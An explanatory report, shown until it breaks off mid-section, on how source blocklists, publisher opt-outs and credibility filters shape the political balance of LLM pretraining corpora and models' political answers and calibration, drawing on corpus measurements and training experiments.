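Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the main open pretraining corpora, but harm lists are unlikely to be the reason. Opt-outs have a clearer political pattern. News outlets near the centre refuse AI crawlers far more often than partisan ones, so a developer who honours the refusals loses much of the centrist reporting and keeps most of the partisan argument. Filtering by credibility ratings would remove a different set of outlets, along with many accurate articles.

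### The political balance of three corpora

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled English documents from several corpora, including RefinedWeb, Dolma 3 (the corpus behind Olmo 3) and the older Pile. In the September 2026 version, two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The prompt defined left and right in American terms, with "death tax" as an example of a right-leaning phrase and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one. If one model chose left or right and the other chose neutral, the researchers used the left or right label.

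| Corpus | Documents sampled | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

The other 94 percent or so counted as neutral, a label that covers everything from centrist commentary to cancer research.

The samples are large, so the main uncertainty comes from the classifier. On 2,923 American news articles labelled by people, it identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles and 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. On 145 partisan documents from Dolma, it identified 89 percent of the right-leaning documents and 81 percent of the left-leaning ones. If these misses were its only errors, the true ratio in Dolma 3 would be between about 1.9 and 2.3.

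Neutral documents mislabelled as partisan could matter more, because nearly all the documents are neutral. The classifier labelled 14 percent of the neutral news articles partisan. If a tenth of Dolma 3 resembled those articles, such mistakes would account for nearly a quarter of the documents labelled partisan. The share of partisan text is therefore less certain than the direction of the imbalance.

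As a check, the team counted documents from 94 well-known American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6 percent of the matching documents in Dolma 3 and 85.9 percent in RefinedWeb. However, 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79 percent, were left-leaning, which weakens the support this check provides. The check also isn't fully independent of the classifier, because the team counted only documents that the classifier had labelled left or right.

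The ratio also varies widely between subjects. The team used another model to judge whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. The table shows the percentage in support among documents that took a side.

| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 79% | 77% |
| Civil rights and minority protections | 76% | 75% |
| A larger welfare state | 68% | 68% |
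| International cooperation and trade | 61% | 59% |
| Restrictions on migration | 46% | 46% |
| Tougher policing and criminal justice | 43% | 42% |
| Spending restraint | 29% | 27% |
| Free markets and deregulation | 26% | 27% |

Documents on the two sides of the migration debate are close to equal in number, and a model trained on either corpus would encounter many arguments for stricter borders. It would also encounter about three documents against free-market policies for every one in favour.

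### Could blocklists have caused the imbalance?

We can't tell from the ratios which political viewpoints a blocklist removes, because nobody has classified the same crawl before and after a developer applied one. Comparing finished corpora is a poor substitute, because they also differ in sources, age, deduplication and quality filters, any of which could change the ratio. For example, Common Crawl supplied only about a quarter of The Pile, while RefinedWeb consists entirely of web pages and leaves out Reddit and Wikipedia.

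Harm lists are unlikely to explain why left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones, though. RefinedWeb's list, which consists mostly of pornographic sites, matched 0.73 percent of pages in its developers' test. Even if all of those pages had been right-leaning political documents, and would have passed the later filters as often as other pages, restoring them would raise the right-leaning share from 1.38 to about 2.1 percent, still well below the left-leaning share of 3.1 percent. Dolma 3 uses RefinedWeb's list combined with FineWeb's, yet it has the lowest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the three corpora.

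The imbalance in RefinedWeb and The Pile can't come from websites refusing AI crawlers either, because both corpora are older than GPTBot, which dates from August 2023. It more likely arises because the people and institutions who publish most in English online lean left on many of these subjects. Quality filters may increase or reduce the imbalance.

The similarity between the corpora fits this explanation. Ceron and colleagues scored each corpus's position on a policy by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by their total. They compared the scores for the eight policies across four corpora, the three above and a smaller one used late in Olmo 3's training. The average correlation between two corpora was 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. They conclude that developers' filtering largely preserves a corpus's broad political direction but changes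 how strongly it leans on some issues. The scores also correlate with the answers of models trained on these corpora.

A blocklist could remove a minority's arguments and still leave a correlation this high. In RefinedWeb, 234 sampled documents supported restrictions on migration and 280 opposed them. If a blocklist removed a few sites containing 5% of the supporting documents, the share in support would fall only from 45.5% to 44.3%. The correlation would hardly change, even if those sites contained an argument that appeared nowhere else.

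### Centrist outlets opt out most often

Opt-outs select sites much more strongly. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that 60.0 percent of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. The gap had widened quickly since September 2023, when the figures were 23 and 4.6 percent.

The researchers took their lists from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets' political leaning and factual accuracy. Of the sites still working, 3,299 were reputable and 672 published misinformation, a ratio of nearly five to one. A developer who dropped every site that blocked at least one AI crawler would keep 1,391 of the reputable sites and 627 of the misinformation sites, a ratio of 2.2 to one. These ratios are based on the number of sites, and a large newspaper publishes far more text than a small conspiracy site.

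The comparison is partly political, because the reputable list includes only science sites and outlets rated at or near the centre. A strongly conservative or progressive outlet with a good record for accuracy is on neither list.

Some sites also block crawlers at the server, regardless of what their robots.txt file permits. When the researchers requested pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8 percent of the reputable sites and 25.6 percent of the misinformation sites appeared to block them. For this crawler at least, the robots.txt figures overstate the difference in what a developer could collect. The test covered only two crawler names, both Anthropic's, so it doesn't show how often sites block Common Crawl, the source of most open corpora.

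In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined how refusal of GPTBot varied with partisan leaning among 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check and about 15,200 websites of all kinds. For the larger group, they used an older dataset that had linked Twitter accounts to American voter records to measure which party's supporters shared each site. The table shows the percentage refusing GPTBot.

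| How the sites were classified | Centre | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the news outlet | 58.0% | 19.6% | 4.1% |
| Party of the people sharing the site | 18.5% | 7.3% | 7.0% |

By both measures, sites near the centre refuse crawlers most often. The difference between left and right is large among rated news outlets but absent among websites in general. The higher rate near the centre is recent. In September 2022, sites with mixed audiences and sites with partisan audiences refused Common Crawl's crawler at almost the same rate (2.6 and 3.0 percent).

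Suppose a corpus has equal amounts of text from centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets, and the outlets within each group are the same size. If the developer honours every refusal of GPTBot, the centre's share falls from 33 to 19 percent, while the left's rises to 37 percent and the right's to 44 percent. Opt-outs by news outlets would therefore reduce the left-leaning imbalance that Ceron and colleagues measured. If all the partisan documents in a corpus came from outlets like these, a left-to-right ratio of 1.77 would fall to about 1.48. The change in a real corpus would be smaller, because much of its partisan text comes from blogs, campaign groups and other sites.

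Some change of this kind has already appeared in FineWeb. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that sites with strongly partisan audiences supplied 27.7 percent of its tokens in 2020 and 31.0 percent in 2025. Elsewhere they report much larger increases since 2023, of 54.6 percent for left-leaning sites and 43.5 percent for right-leaning ones, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. They do not claim that opt-outs caused it.

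"Partisan" is also a broad label. The word pairs most typical of the left-leaning group include "grants" with "NIH", the American medical research agency, and "student" with "Yale". Those most typical of the right-leaning group include "Jesus" with "God". The groups evidently contain many university and church websites, and a larger share of such text doesn't mean a corpus contains more political propaganda.

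Still, the remaining left- and right-leaning sites describe contested subjects differently. The words that most distinctively accompanied "immigrant" were "Republicans", "border" and "detention" on left-leaning sites, and "illegal", "border" and "Trump" on right-leaning ones. "Transgender" appeared with "people" and "rights" on the left, and with "children" and "school" on the right. As centrist sites drop out of the data, these partisan associations make up a larger share of what a model learns to predict.

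### Named outlets and newer counts

An older count in Press Gazette, a British trade publication, listed Fox News, Newsmax, Breitbart and GB News among the right-leaning outlets that did not block AI crawlers. The Murdoch family's other titles, unlike Fox News, did block them. The Daily Beast, a liberal site, did not.

Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reports that 79 percent of almost 100 leading British and American news sites now block at least one crawler used for AI training. Each large site that remains open can therefore have more influence on what a corpus that respects these blocks contains.

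Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post* and the *Washington Post* refuse other crawlers but allow OpenAI's because of licensing agreements with the company. OpenAI can therefore collect conservative and liberal newspapers that an open project honouring the same robots.txt files would have to leave out.

In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) studied more rated outlets than Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did, following 8,082 news domains until December 2025. Outlets rated least biased or left of centre made up 52 percent of the sample but between 75 and 92 percent of the outlets refusing any given AI company's crawlers. For most companies, the researchers counted only crawlers that fetch pages for search and live answers, which publishers may treat differently from training crawlers.

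They also measured the remaining outlets' average political leaning, giving more weight to outlets with more search traffic in 2022. The average drifted slightly to the right as publishers refused the crawlers for ChatGPT and Perplexity. All the averages they plotted lie between about −0.5 and +0.2 on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

For Google's Gemini, the average lean stayed roughly flat. This result may be more relevant to pretraining, because nearly all the refusals counted for Gemini name Google-Extended, which controls training as well as live answers. Evidently, many centrist outlets can leave without much change in the average lean of the rest. The loss of the centre may also not show up in an average, since equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text would produce the same figure as neutral reporting.

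### Government-controlled news in English crawls

The mix of news from state-owned and state-influenced outlets has changed more. Li and colleagues found that, in the English crawls behind FineWeb, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39 percent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. The rest came from editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC.

The share of pages from controlled outlets rose in two steps. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady, which brought the controlled share to about 60 percent. It stayed there until mid-2024, when the number of independent pages fell several-fold and the controlled share climbed to 93 percent within about a year. Li and colleagues infer from the page counts that this second rise came from independent publishers opting out, and the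 timing fits the wider increase in refusals.

Part of the rise depends on how the researchers classified American outlets. They applied 2025 ratings to every year, so Voice of America counts as controlled throughout. The United States has more English pages in the dataset than any other country, so this decision affects the totals. When they used 2022 ratings instead, the controlled share still rose from 33 to 82 percent.

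State media's share of all pages in these crawls fell from 0.36 percent in 2013 to 0.19 percent in 2025. The drop came from independent public broadcasters, which fell from about 0.22 to 0.013 percent of all pages, while government-controlled outlets rose slightly, from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent.

The loss matters most for questions on which governments disagree. Li and colleagues extracted statements from the English-language articles of Russian and Ukrainian state outlets. A typical Russian statement is that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one is that Russia "annexed" it. The collection had 215,984 of these articles from the Russian outlets and 4,066 from the Ukrainian ones, a ratio of 53 to one. Private newspapers also report the Ukrainian position, so the imbalance across a whole corpus is surely much smaller. But many of those newspapers refuse crawlers too, and Chinese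 official wording has spread far beyond official sites.

### The case for excluding outlets with poor ratings

A developer could try to counter this trend by dropping news outlets with low credibility ratings. Rating outlets is much cheaper than checking articles. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports paying professional fact-checkers 10 dollars for each article they assessed. At that price, checking each of the 118 million state media articles that Li and colleagues collected once would cost nearly 1.2 billion dollars.

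Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings of news sites in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* and found that they generally correlated highly. One set came from Ad Fontes Media, which has at least three analysts read each article, with left, right and centrist views represented. Another came from eight professional fact-checkers who judged 60 sites. The agreement makes it less likely that a rating merely reflects one organisation's politics, although raters could share blind spots.

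Poorly rated outlets can also repeat false claims faster than fact-checkers correct them. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2018) tracked 120 such sources for about ten months around the 2016 American election. They published 389,569 articles, while seven fact-checking organisations published 15,053, or about one for every 26. The researchers read a sample of the sources' articles and found that the vast majority contained some type of misinformation. Removing these sources would reduce how often the false claims appear in the training data, making a model less likely to learn them.

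### Accurate articles from unreliable outlets

The main objection is that one rating covers a whole outlet, even though its articles vary in accuracy. *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation* (2022) provides a rough estimate of how closely ratings track false claims. The researchers grouped 3,000 health posts by the credibility of the sources they linked to, then checked the posts for false claims. They found false claims in 5.33 percent of posts linking to the more credible sources. Posts linking to sources rated "not credible" were 3.67 times as likely to contain one, which implies a rate of about 20 percent.

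The ratings are informative, but a filter based on them would be crude. If it removed 1,000 posts linking to sources rated "not credible", about 200 would contain false claims and 800 would be posts in which the researchers found none. A stricter filter that also excluded the intermediate "less credible" group would do worse. False claims appeared in 8.5 percent of posts linking to that group, which was not significantly different from the rate for credible sources. Excluding the group would remove nearly eleven posts without a false claim for every post with one.

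These figures come from short posts about health, and people may share an unreliable site's accurate articles more or less often than its false ones. The figures differ sharply from the 2018 study, in which most sampled articles were misinformation. The two studies used different lists, subjects and definitions, and an article can mislead without stating anything plainly false. A developer would need to check a sample of articles from the sites on its own blocklist before assuming either figure applies.

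Ratings also measure more than accuracy. *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* (2021) lists some of the criteria that the company NewsGuard uses to score news sites. A site earns 22 points if it does not repeatedly publish false content, and 7.5 points if it clearly labels advertising. A site that fails to label advertising may still report a council vote correctly.

The political effect of a credibility filter would depend on which outlets have poor ratings. Among the domains that Zhou and colleagues studied, 17.7 percent were on the far right and 8.1 percent on the far left. If poor ratings were equally common in both groups, the filter would remove about twice as many far-right outlets. The difference wouldn't prove that the raters were biased, since the outlets may differ in number and accuracy. But the filter would still leave less text in which people who hold those views explain them.

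A filter based on credibility ratings would not affect most websites. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a dataset that pools many existing ratings, covers 24,000 domains, while RefinedWeb drew on 33 million. Even if a developer removed every poorly rated outlet, fringe positions could remain in the training data through unrated blogs and forums.

If a developer honoured every refusal in *Is Misinformation More Open?* and also dropped the misinformation sites, 1,391 of the 3,971 working sites would remain. All of them are science sites or outlets rated at or near the centre. A model could learn from them that a fringe view exists and why its critics reject it, but it would have to learn the supporters' reasons from unrated sites.

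## Does changing the sources change a model's political answers?

Changing a model's training text can change its political answers, and in one experiment a few thousand news articles were enough. But that experiment added training text to an existing model, whereas a blocklist removes text before training starts. The evidence on removing text, and on normally trained models, is weaker or less direct.

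### Adding Chinese state media

Waight and colleagues, who found official Chinese phrases across thousands of unrelated websites, also tested what such text does to a model. They chose Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They then gave copies of it continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on added text. Each copy trained on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

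- newspaper articles that followed a government script
- other articles from state-controlled news, similar to the scripted ones in topic, year and length
- web pages from CulturaX, similar in length, with state-coordinated text left out

Each copy trained on 64,000 documents, and the team saved a version after every 6,400. Every version, along with a base model without any added Chinese text, then had the same post-training in English so that it could answer questions. The team asked 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o judged whether the base model or the retrained one had given the answer more favourable to the government.

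After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model won almost 80 percent of the comparisons. It would have won about half if the added text had made no difference. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the result. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less.

A win rate measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, but some of the changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the base model and the version trained on CulturaX pages both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

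The scripted articles had a larger effect than the CulturaX control pages, so not just any Chinese text has the same effect. They also had a larger effect than the matched control articles, so the subjects and dates of the news don't explain the difference. The remaining explanation is the way the scripts describe events, perhaps helped by repetition, since many newspapers print the same script. The matched articles also came from state-controlled outlets, so comparing them with the scripted ones understates the effect of state control as a whole.

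The scripted articles, which were in simplified Chinese, also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less in Korean. These languages share some tokens with simplified Chinese.

### Why adding text is not the reverse of removing it

We can't infer from this experiment that blocking China's official news sites would make a model's answers less favourable by the same amount.

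One reason is that Waight and colleagues trained their model on the state media after everything else, as they point out. Later training partly overwrites what a model learned earlier, and models memorise more of the text they encounter late in training. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens.

Llama 2's training data also included so little Chinese that a few thousand added articles could outweigh the rest of its Chinese-language text on Chinese politics. By contrast, state-coordinated text makes up a small share of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, and some of the other documents describe the same events differently.

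Removal would also be incomplete, because most of the matching documents are on sites that a list of official domains would miss.

These differences suggest that blocking the sites would have a smaller effect than adding the articles did, but the experiment doesn't set an upper limit on that effect. The researchers used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model, and they added at most 64,000 documents. CulturaX contains millions of matching documents, and removing them all might change a model's answers a lot.

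The result is more relevant to cases where independent news sites opt out and state outlets stay, because the mix of sources then shifts in the same direction as in the experiment, though much more gradually.

### Partisan news and Reddit

An older experiment compared partisan sources with each other. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit forums. They first removed text that a classifier marked as potentially hateful, so a harm filter would have had little reason to remove what remained.

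The models then responded to the 62 statements of the political compass test, an online questionnaire that scores social and economic views from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). Their scores generally moved left after training on left-leaning text and right after training on right-leaning text. The most striking shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which moved from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit forums.

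Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. Reddit text moved its economic score by an average of 0.90 points and news by 0.61. Training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the model to the ends of either scale.

The gap between Reddit and news gives some reason to think that blocking Reddit, as Penedo and colleagues did for RefinedWeb, affects a model's views on social issues more than blocking a similar amount of news would. But the measurements are crude, so the direction of the shifts is probably more reliable than their size. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so the researchers testing it had it complete a sentence about whether it agreed with each statement, then compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". They also acknowledge that the questionnaire has been criticized for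 vague statements and unclear scoring.

Partisan text also affected tasks that don't ask for an opinion. Feng and colleagues trained four of the RoBERTa versions to detect hate speech, and their overall accuracy was almost the same, between 88.3 and 88.8 percent on one dataset. But the versions with left-leaning text scored about 1 to 2 points higher on hate speech against Black people, while the version with right-leaning Reddit text scored highest on hate speech against white people. In identifying misinformation, models were stricter with outlets of the opposite political leaning.

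### Removing Reddit and adding 4chan

The study design closest to a domain blocklist is to train models from scratch with and without a source. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared 25 models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining data. Some were trained with one source, such as Reddit, left out.

The study measured social stereotypes, not political opinions. Its two tests compare paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. A score of 50 percent means a model has no overall preference for the stereotyped sentences. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50 percent on both tests, but it raised the race scores on one test and lowered them on the other. The pattern of stereotypes stayed broadly similar across all 25 models.

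Some of the changes may be due to chance. The team also examined ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, which sets things like a model's initial weights. Their overall scores on one test differed by up to 3.94 percentage points, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points. One model trained without Reddit is therefore not enough to show that removing Reddit caused a change in a single category.

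The stereotypes appeared early. In one model they formed mostly within the first 7 percent of pretraining and then changed little, even during post-training. This may be because the mix of sources stays much the same for most of a normal training run. When Waight's team changed the mix abruptly at the end, the answers changed quickly.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a source that many developers would want to block, the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch, keeping the amount of C4 text constant at about 20 billion tokens and varying the 4chan share from zero to 25 percent.

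As expected, models trained on more 4chan text generally wrote more toxic text, but their toxicity was easier to reduce afterwards. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts, where lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
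| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes, so the researchers need to find the pattern of activity that corresponds to toxicity. We can picture this pattern as a direction in space. A model represents more concepts than it has independent directions, so some concepts overlap, and steering away from one also disturbs others.

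The researchers studied this overlap in a tiny artificial model. They defined a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other concept, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap. Entanglement was high for a concept that rarely appeared in the training data, and it fell as they added examples of it. A model that has read almost no toxic text may therefore be unable to separate toxicity cleanly from other concepts.

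The evidence from the full-sized models fits this explanation. The team trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of individual parts of each model. When 4chan text made up 25 percent of the training data, the classifiers were about 1 percentage point more accurate on average, and more of them were highly accurate. The average gain is small, but steering uses only the 30 most informative parts, so it benefits from a few very informative ones.

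Adding toxic text helped steering most when it made up around 10 percent of the training data, and strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. With strong steering, deliberate attacks succeeded on 38.5 percent of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46 percent for the C4 model, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Blocking a hateful site can make a model less toxic at first but harder to correct later. The same could be true of political positions. If a model is trained on very little writing by people who hold a view, developers might find it harder to make the model recognise that view or represent it fairly. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and small models trained on one cleaned corpus may behave differently from large ones trained on the open web.

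### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Censorship in China has created a rough natural experiment. The government has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia since 2015, and most people there use Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia whose staff review edits before publication. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared word embeddings trained on the two encyclopedias. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents how a word is used, so words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. Many language programs relied on embeddings before today's models.

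The researchers measured whether political words were closer to positive words or to negative ones. One comparison used words common in Chinese propaganda, such as "stability" and "chaos", and the other used general words of praise and criticism. The table gives some of the effect sizes, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means Baidu Baike is less favourable than Wikipedia. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

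| Subject | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Protests and petitions | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of the results match what the researchers expected from censorship, but the last row is contradictory. The researchers suggest that Baidu Baike contains too little about dissidents for their names to acquire a clear association. Two thirds of the 18 people studied had more pages linking to them in Chinese Wikipedia than in Baidu Baike, although Baidu Baike was 16 times the size. Leaving out a subject may therefore give a model a vague or unstable picture of it instead of a hostile one.

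The differences also affected a practical task. Yang and Roberts trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, changing only the embeddings. The best type of program was right 82.8 percent of the time with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6 percent with Wikipedia's, but the two versions made errors on different subjects. Programs using Baidu Baike's embeddings rated headlines about freedom and protest more negatively than those using Wikipedia's. One headline was about Taiwan's president hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. Human readers and the Wikipedia version labelled it positive, but the Baidu Baike version labelled it negative.

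This comparison can't isolate the effect of censorship, as Yang and Roberts acknowledge. The encyclopedias have different writers and differ greatly in size. The block also discouraged people from writing for Wikipedia, including people outside mainland China, so censorship affected the uncensored encyclopedia too.

Commercial chatbots show a related difference between languages. In another study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine human judges couldn't tell which was which. The judges found the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance.

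Chinese writers might be fonder of their own country whether or not the state controls the media, so the team also looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to answer more favourably to the government in the local language than in English. The team has since repeated these comparisons with newer models. The pattern fits an effect of state media, but it is weaker evidence than the training experiment because countries with and without a free press differ in many other ways.

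### Correlations between corpora and answers

Correlations between a corpus and a model's answers are even weaker evidence. Ceron and colleagues counted documents for and against eight broad policies and measured whether models supported those policies. They used 239 statements from European voting guides, such as one about free childcare. They presented each statement in 72 versions and collected 30 answers to each, because a model's answer can change with the wording.

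The average correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data was 0.88. The correlation was 0.92 for the base version of Olmo 3 and its main pretraining corpus, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, and 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile. The Pythia correlation was not statistically significant. Pythia also gave many invalid answers, so its result is weak evidence either way.

Each of these correlations uses only eight data points, one for each policy. A bigger problem is that the corpora are so similar that a model that matches its own corpus will usually match the others almost as well. The results therefore can't show that a model's positions depend on the particular sources its developers kept. Ceron and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of causation, and that changing the data might not change the answers in proportion.

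Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, had the same difficulty with more specific questions. They asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, and searched five corpora for documents about the same cases. The answers of two versions of OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo series, correlated with its training corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63. Both versions' answers matched the corpus better than they matched American survey respondents.

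But most of the other models also correlated with Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training data is secret. The match may reflect views that are common across English-language websites. If so, blocking a few sites would change little, because other sites express similar views. That would support the redundancy assumption for common opinions, but these correlations can't show whether a less common opinion has disappeared.

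### What post-training changes

Developers can also change a model's political answers after pretraining. Olmo 3's post-training text was more lopsided toward the left than its pretraining text. Ceron and colleagues counted 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the first stage of post-training, where the model learns from example conversations. The ratio was 4.46 in the next stage, where it learns which of two answers people prefer, compared with 1.77 in the main pretraining corpus.

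The second ratio is harder to interpret because preference training teaches a model to avoid the rejected answers. A rejected left-leaning answer would therefore push the model to the right.

About 2.6 percent of the documents in the first stage of post-training were partisan, compared with 6 percent in the pretraining corpus, which is more than a thousand times larger. But post-training comes last, and Waight's experiment shows that a small amount of text late in training can have a large effect on a model's answers.

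Even so, the direction of Olmo 3's political leanings doesn't seem to come from post-training. The base model already leaned the same way on the eight policies, though more weakly and less consistently. The correlation between the model's leanings and its data rose only from about 0.92 to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. Base models are bad at following instructions, so part of the apparent strengthening may come from the model learning to answer the question. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' answers on the court cases and their post-training data.

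An experiment on non-political choices suggests how each of the two stages might affect a model's answers. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) sent thousands of requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" to Olmo 3. They called a preference deep if the model kept giving the same answer when they put the request in different everyday situations, and shallow if it didn't. One version of the model chose the monarch butterfly every time in response to the original request, and 93 percent of the time when the request was reworded.

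Post-training mostly added shallow preferences, which depended on wording. The model had shallow preferences on 8.0 percent of the requests before post-training and 38.9 percent after all its stages, while deep preferences rose from 9.8 to 12.6 percent. The deepest preferences were the most likely to match the pretrained model's preferred answer, and later training to make answers more varied removed fewer of them.

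If political views behave in the same way, post-training could change how a model answers a familiar political question but leave older tendencies in place when a user approaches the subject differently. That is uncertain, since an opinion on immigration is very different from a favourite butterfly. Given this possibility, a researcher testing the effects of a blocklist should ask about each issue in many ways.

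A developer's choices can make a large difference to a model's political answers. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 percent of the questions they asked. The companies use different pretraining data and post-training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

Their Llama experiment provides better evidence that effects of pretraining can survive post-training. Every version had the same post-training, and the differences between them remained. But that post-training taught the models to follow ordinary instructions in English. Training a model specifically to give balanced answers about Chinese politics might remove more of the difference.

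## What does exclusion do to calibration on contested questions?

Excluding sites changes how common each side of a dispute is in the training text, and a model's probabilities tend to shift with it. If the text matched public opinion beforehand, the change makes opinion calibration worse. The effect on factual calibration depends on how often the excluded side was right. No published experiment seems to measure either kind of calibration before and after a developer excludes sites, so the evidence comes from arithmetic, theory and experiments on related problems.

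### How a filter shifts the balance

Suppose a share p of the documents about a dispute assert a claim, A, and the rest assert the opposite, B. A filter keeps a share r_A of the documents for A and a share r_B of those for B. A's share of the remaining documents is then:

p·r_A / (p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 documents assert A and the other 700 assert B, so A's share, p, is 0.30. The filter keeps 40 percent of the documents for A, because many are on blocked sites, and 95 percent of those for B. That leaves 120 documents for A and 665 for B, so A's share falls to 120/785, or about 0.15. The change in share depends only on the ratio between the two retention rates, so a filter that removed 60 percent of the documents on each side would leave A's share at 0.30.

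Training pushes the model towards the proportions in the filtered corpus. If a share s of the documents continue a sentence with A, and the model gives A a probability of q, its average error is −s·ln(q) − (1 − s)·ln(1 − q). This is lowest when q equals s, so a model that perfectly fits a filtered corpus in which s is 0.15 gives A a probability of 0.15. Real models also use context, such as a newspaper's name at the top of a page, and generalise from related subjects, so the actual shift could be smaller or larger.

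The table shows how far off the model would be if its probability for A were also its estimate of how many people believe A, or of how likely A is to be true.

| Situation | Correct figure | Error without the filter | Error with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the public believes A | 30% | 0 points | 15 points |
| 10% of the public believes A | 10% | 20 points | 5 points |
| A is false | 0% | 30 points | 15 points |
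| A is true | 100% | 70 points | 85 points |

Factual calibration describes many answers together. Across 100 disputes with these same numbers, the model is calibrated without the filter if A is true in 30 of them, and with the filter if A is true in about 15. The filter therefore improves calibration if A is true in fewer than about 23 of the disputes and worsens it if A is true in more. To tell which is the case, a developer would need to know how often the blocked sites are right when they contradict most other sites. Credibility ratings don't measure this, because they cover everything a site publishes.

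If a developer honours every opt-out, the retention rates for reputable news sites and misinformation sites are close to those in the example. A could then stand for a newspaper's correction of a false story, and B for the false story.

A model can also learn the balance of opinion from a single poll report. When a user asks, it might correctly state that 30 percent of people believe A, yet barely mention A when summarising the debate. The formula probably predicts the model's summaries better than its direct answers.

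Small minorities are easy to overlook in such measurements. If 1 percent of the documents assert a view, the same retention rates reduce its share to 0.4 percent. An error of 0.6 percentage points would hardly affect an average over many survey questions, although the view has lost more than half its share of the text.

### Facts that appear only once

A mathematical result about rare facts might seem useful for predicting the errors that exclusion causes. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can't work these out from a general rule the way it can with arithmetic. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication year of a novel as another example.

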